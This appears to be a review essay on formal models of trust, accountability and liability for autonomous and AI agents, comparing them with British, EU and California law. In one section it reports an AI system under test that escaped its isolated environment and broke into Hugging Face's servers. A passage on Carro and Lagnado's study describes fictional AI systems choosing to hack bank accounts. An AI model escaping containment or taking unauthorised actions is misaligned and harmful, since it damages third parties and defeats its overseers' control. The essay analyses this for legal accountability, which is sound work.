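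In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) begin with a model in which trust depends only on ability. The first refinement adds what the trusting agent knows about the other agent's abilities, and the second adds the other agent's commitment to the task. After both refinements, a user can trust a vehicle with 5 kg of groceries only if the vehicle can deliver them, the user knows it can, and the vehicle has committed to the job.

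They verify that no agent trusts itself with a task and that each task always has a group that can deliver it. In the first model, however, the formula for the second property requires only that some non-empty group of agents exists. Ability, knowledge and commitment appear in the formula only after refinement, so the proof for the first model establishes very little.

*Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles* (Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2025) applies the method to a more detailed case. In its initial model, a dispatcher can give any task to any vehicle it can reach. Five refinements then add conditions.

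| Model | What it adds | Statements to prove | Proved automatically | Proved manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Tasks, which must start before they finish | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| M1 | Agents, vehicles and capabilities | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| M2 | Trust based on ability | 29 | 27 | 2 |
| M3 | The dispatcher's knowledge | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| M4 | The vehicle's commitment | 31 | 24 | 6 |
| M5 | Vehicle states, such as delivering or returning | 24 | 22 | 2 |

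The last refinement is the most useful addition to the 2023 work because it checks that the conditions for trust still hold when a vehicle changes state. However, the reported counts need correcting, since they add up to 131 statements while the abstract gives 93, and one statement in M4 appears under neither kind of proof.

The printed model also has a more serious problem. The guard that should check whether a vehicle is capable of a task requires only one of the necessary capabilities, so a van with enough range but too little space for the load would pass. Requiring every capability would fix this. Another guard prevents an agent that has already trusted one vehicle from trusting another, so a dispatcher could not line up a backup. Proofs in Rodin show that a model is consistent with its stated conditions, but engineers still have to check that those conditions are right.

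Altamimi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the model in real deliveries. It assumes perfect communication and no malicious agents, and it represents trust as either present or absent. It also doesn't update trust as conditions change, which they leave to future work. Such updates would matter when a vehicle's battery runs down after the dispatcher has approved it. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi later argued that static verification cannot capture how trust changes, and proposed extending formal methods to cover both these changes and the values of the people affected.

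### Agents that care about others' payoffs

*The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which an agent behaves responsibly to the extent that it takes other agents' welfare into account. In the earlier papers, responsibility depends instead on whether an agent could have prevented an outcome. The 2026 model has no unit that calculates responsibility, and no tasks or sanctions.

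An agent *a* has the utility

u(a) = [π(a) + Σ γ^d(b) π(b)] / [1 + Σ γ^d(b)],

where π is a payoff and the sums run over *a*'s neighbours *b* in a network. Elasticity, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much *a* identifies with others in general. The distance d(b) measures how remote *a* feels from a particular neighbour. With one neighbour, the weight on the other's payoff is w = γ^d.

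The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting | Cooperating is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cooperates | 6 | 10 / (1 + w) | w ≥ 2/3 |
| Other defects | 10w / (1 + w) | 1 | w ≥ 1/9 |

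An agent with elasticity 0.8 gives a neighbour at distance 1 a weight of 0.8, so it cooperates. At distance 2, the weight is 0.64, and the agent does better by defecting against a cooperator.

Agents also play against others who are not their neighbours. The model estimates an agent's distance to an indirect contact from the distances along the shortest path between the two. If every link on the path has the same distance, the estimate does not depend on the number of links, so trust does not necessarily decrease as the path gets longer. Agents with no path between them give no weight to each other's payoffs.

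In the simulations, 25 agents in a random network played against one another for 100 rounds. They then updated their distances to their neighbours and played another 100 rounds. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each setting with 10 random seeds.

| Elasticity | Games with mutual cooperation | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05–0.35) | 22% | 18,031 |
| Medium (0.35–0.65) | 64% | 26,125 |
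| High (0.65–0.95) | 83% | 27,803 |

The rewards are consistent with each agent playing 24 others for 200 rounds. If so, universal cooperation would earn each agent 28,800, and agents with medium elasticity get about 91% of that. But average rewards can hide exploitation. When one player defects against a cooperator, the average payoff is 5, close to the 6 from mutual cooperation, even though the cooperator gets nothing.

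Cooperation unsurprisingly rises with elasticity, because the utility function includes concern for others. The results are more informative about how much concern is enough in this game. They may not carry over to other networks, since in two other types a few agents earned high rewards and many earned very little.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared their agents with agents that chose at random and agents that copied the other player's last move 90% of the time. Their own agents earned more and cooperated mutually in almost 60% of games. Both baselines are simple, and a strategy that sometimes forgives a defection would have been a harder test.

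They also claim that agents cannot game the model by behaving well at first and exploiting others later, because the distances keep changing. They did not test this. In the comparison with the baselines, every agent in a run used the same strategy, so no agent faced a deliberate exploiter.

An exploiter could still look like a fairly good partner, because the distance updates depend on the utility an agent gets from each neighbour. An agent with a weight of 0.9 gets a utility of about 4.7 when it cooperates and the other defects, since its utility also reflects the defector's 10 points. It would get only 1 by defecting in return. Adding one permanent defector to the 25 agents would be a simple test of this.

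## What the work offers to liability law and AI governance

When a driverless car causes a crash, a court has to decide who is liable. Traffic law has usually held the driver liable. The old maxim that a person who acts through another is treated as acting themselves does not settle the question for a driverless car. In their 2022 position paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that a judge would have to consider the abilities and motives of the people in the car, the firms that made its key parts, the designers of its decision-making software and the bodies that run the road infrastructure.

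Even if a government made every autonomous system legal to use, a court would still have to find out which component of a system had caused an illegal act.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also argue that if every failure needs a long investigation by lawyers and experts, automating transport will save drivers' work but create a great deal of work for courts. They therefore want software that analyses the logs after a crash and works out who is sanctionable and to what extent, using whichever theory of responsibility the legal authorities follow. They call this decision support and say they do not want to automate the judiciary. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) likewise holds that courts should settle responsibility, with help from automated reasoning tools.

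Yazdanpanah and colleagues want the sanctions to punish individual agents and also to steer their behaviour, and through it the group's behaviour, towards human values.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they are not proposing to make artefacts liable, but they also say that any agent with a degree of autonomy should take a degree of liability. Suppose a tool assigns a car's software 40% of the responsibility for a crash. The software has no money, so somebody else must pay its share, but the paper has no rule for deciding whether that is the maker, the owner or an insurer.

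### What to record

Recording every action and message in an autonomous system would be expensive. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that formal definitions can identify the minimum a system must log for someone to judge responsibility later.

That minimum depends on the definition. For the 2021 accountability method, the log has to record who had which task and when, and the states leading up to the failure. Blameworthiness also requires a record of what each agent could observe. But the 2021 shares don't depend on conduct, so a minimal log for the vaccine project could leave out the fact that a₁ brought its five units, which a₁'s owner would want to show first in court. Unless the law has already fixed one theory of responsibility, it would be safer to log more than any single theory needs.

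### When two norms conflict

Yazdanpanah and colleagues show why a tool that checks one norm at a time is not enough, using the example of a driverless car carrying a passenger who urgently needs medical attention. If the car keeps to the safe speed limit, it is more likely to reach the hospital late and harm the passenger, but going faster breaks a safety norm.

The difficulty is easy to state in ATL if we simplify the example so that the car is certain to be late unless it speeds.

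| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ □ ¬speeding | The car can keep to the limit | Yes |
| ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ ◇ on time | The car can arrive on time | Yes |
| ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ (□ ¬speeding ∧ ◇ on time) | The car can do both | No |

The car could have satisfied either norm but not both. Whatever it does, it is therefore responsible if each norm is tested separately and excused if both are tested together.

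Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose ranking the norms, using argumentation theory (the formal study of how one argument defeats another) and methods that select norms by the values they serve. They do not specify how a ranking would change a verdict, but a natural rule would excuse an agent for breaking a norm if obeying it would have meant breaking a higher-ranked one.

| Ranking | If the car speeds | If the car keeps to the limit |
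|---|---|---|
| Passenger's health first | Excused | Responsible for arriving late |
| Speed limit first | Responsible for speeding | Excused |

They want a set of rankings based on different normative theories and explicitly do not aim for a single ranking. This is reasonable for a tool that advises a judge, who can look at both rows and choose. It is less helpful to an engineer, who has to program the car with one ranking before the journey starts.

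A car that follows its owner's instruction to keep its plans private may withhold information that another car needs to avoid a collision. Dastani and Yazdanpanah also describe a car that could avoid hitting a pedestrian by running off the road, but whose manufacturer designed it to put its passengers' safety first. They doubt that the car is excused just because running off the road scored badly on its own preferences. It should not be, since a manufacturer could then excuse its products in advance through the preferences it gave them.

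### What three current laws require

A numerical degree of responsibility helps a court only if the law has a use for it. In Britain, the victim of a driverless car usually doesn't need one, because under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorised self-driving entity, a firm that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for many offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself. The new system is still incomplete, as the safety principles that will guide the authorisation and monitoring of vehicles were a draft under consultation in September 2026, when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*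 (2026) supported them on behalf of the transport technology industry.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also assigns liability by rule. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, and if several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs.

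California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The law removes this defence but doesn't specify how to divide liability. Other California law requires percentages of fault, because when several defendants are at fault, each generally pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering.

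| Law | Liability to the victim | Where a share could matter |
|---|---|---|
| British motor law | The insurer pays | When the insurer recovers money from others |
| Revised EU directive | Any liable firm can have to pay in full | When the firms settle up among themselves |
| California, with AB 316 | Depends on the claim | When a court divides fault between defendants |

These rules also assign liability to parties that would not be responsible under Yazdanpanah's definitions. An insurer has to pay for a crash it could not have prevented, and a manufacturer has to pay for a defect it did not know about. The 2022 paper ties liability to breaking a norm and treats knowledge as crucial to it, but sets aside the differences between criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. Its notion of liability is therefore close to sanctionability and describes liability without fault poorly.

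The formal work is more relevant once the victim has been paid and the firms dispute who should bear the cost. English courts divide such costs by what is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility for the damage. A judge doing this would care what each party did, which is reflected in Mu and Najib's counterfactual shares but not in the 2021 accountability shares.

### Chains of agents from different companies

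AB 316 leaves a gap when several companies' systems act together. Srinivasan describes company X's coordinating agent passing part of a job to company Y's agent, which then calls company Z's. No human chose this combination. Product liability rules for component parts assume that someone selected the parts in advance, and the rules that make an employer liable for an employee assume that someone authorised the act. A court could treat the three companies as joint wrongdoers, but it would need to know what each agent passed to the next, and most such systems don't record this.

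Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Legislators would then have to choose whether to make every company liable for the whole harm, divide liability in proportion to fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

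Yazdanpanah's methods would help mainly with the second option. The proposed log would record which agent had which task and when, which is much of what the accountability method needs, but it would not record what else each agent could have done. An agent that can write and run its own code has far more possible actions than the few open to a delivery van, so experts for the three companies could build different models from the same log and arrive at different shares.

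Even with an agreed model, the shares of responsibility might be too crude. If any one of the three agents could have prevented the harm by refusing its part of the job, each is responsible on its own, and the 2019 game gives each of them a one-third share, even if one planned the whole operation and another only converted a file.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI endangered and misled the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state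 law. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Yazdanpanah's definitions predate the case, and what follows is a new application of them, not an analysis by him or his co-authors.

Accountability requires an assigned task. If nobody gave the AI agents the task of keeping out of other companies' servers, they are not accountable for the break-in, however much they did to cause it. A team at OpenAI is accountable for the failed containment if it had the task of keeping the test environment isolated and was able to do so. Accountability therefore depends on how OpenAI allocated its work, and a company that never gave anyone the task would have no accountable team.

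Plain backward-looking responsibility has the opposite problem, because it includes too many parties. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by not running the test, and Hugging Face, the victim, could have prevented it by taking its servers offline, so both are responsible. Adding a knowledge requirement does not exclude Hugging Face. Even without knowing about the attack, it knew that nobody can break into a disconnected server, so on a literal reading of the definition it is also blameworthy.

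Sanctionability fits best because it includes a norm. No norm required Hugging Face to shut down its service, so Hugging Face is not sanctionable. OpenAI is sanctionable if an established norm required it to prevent its systems from doing this, the norm carried a penalty, and OpenAI knew how to comply. Much of the dispute between California and OpenAI is likely to be about whether the law imposed such a duty. Yazdanpanah's method takes the norms as given, so it cannot answer that question for the court.

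Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The formal definition of blameworthiness requires only that the agent knew how to avoid the outcome, not that it could have foreseen it. A laboratory always knows how to avoid an accident in a test, because it can cancel the test. Asking whether it could have foreseen the accident is a more demanding standard and better separates carelessness from bad luck.

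Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. This is consistent with the 2022 paper, in which sanctions exist to change behaviour. The judge would not need to determine a degree of responsibility, because there is only one defendant and so no responsibility to divide.

### Other accounts of responsibility for AI

Yazdanpanah's work is part of a wider field of research on responsible AI that also involves lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. His University of Southampton profile lists him as the responsible research and innovation champion of a doctoral training centre in AI for sustainability, and as an advisory board member of the Computational Agent Responsibility project.

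The nearest counterpart to his four forms of responsibility is in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), by Porter, Ryan and colleagues at the University of York. It distinguishes causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. In their view, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral duties or be liable, so liability has to trace back to people and institutions. Yazdanpanah's models treat humans and machines alike, so the York analysis could supply the step missing from the 2022 paper, which is identifying the people or firms whose duties covered what the machine did.

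Porter and colleagues illustrate their framework with a crewless ship. A remote operator sees that it is about to collide with another vessel, but loses the connection before she can act. The ship switches to autonomous operation. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its software fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. Porter and colleagues assume that legal duties lie with the communications provider, the operator, the owner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the supplier of the collision-avoidance system.

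The operator's accountability, in Yazdanpanah's sense, depends on whether the model allows the connection to fail at any moment. If it does, she could never guarantee a safe passage by remote control, so she is not accountable. If it doesn't, she could have steered clear until the connection failed, so she is accountable.

When a larger system fails, the nearest human often ends up with the blame. Porter and colleagues call someone who absorbs liability for such failures a "liability sink". Their example is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. A formal model would protect people in her position only if it included the failures that limited what they could do.

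*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) defines accountability differently, as a relationship in which one party must answer to another for its conduct. The first party gives an account, the two debate it, and the second party reaches a judgment. Oren also co-wrote the 2025 work on responsibility-aware strategies, but here he and Cranefield leave aside the question of who was responsible for a failure, which they consider well studied. Yazdanpanah's method could therefore identify whom to question before this process begins.

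In their main example, questioning a robot reveals a fault in its rules. After an earthquake, the robot delivers supplies hours late because it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator changes the rule for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies. An ability-based test could instead list the robot as accountable if a survey would have ensured a timely delivery, even though the robot had done what its rules required.

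Formal definitions also have to work alongside the intuitions of judges and jurors. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

| What the user did | Cause (user, AI) | Blame (user, AI) |
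|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking | 82, 62 | 87, 47 |
| Told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 51, 80 | 50, 74 |
| Neither: the AI chose both the goal and the means | 48, 78 | 49, 73 |

People blamed the AI most when it had chosen to hack, but an AI system cannot be legally liable. Another experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants judged the developer about as much a cause as the AI, and their ratings of the user fell. A jury with the same intuitions could still hold a company liable. However, the participants were judging short fictional stories, while jurors hear evidence and legal instructions before they decide.

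In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI consisted of a language model, which made the plan, and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user still asked only for money. The 2021 sharing rule has the same weakness. If a user and an AI system form the only accountable team, each gets half, but if the modeller counts the AI as two agents, the user's share drops to a third. A court that used such shares would need a rule for what counts as one agent, or each side's experts would divide the system in whatever way favoured their client.
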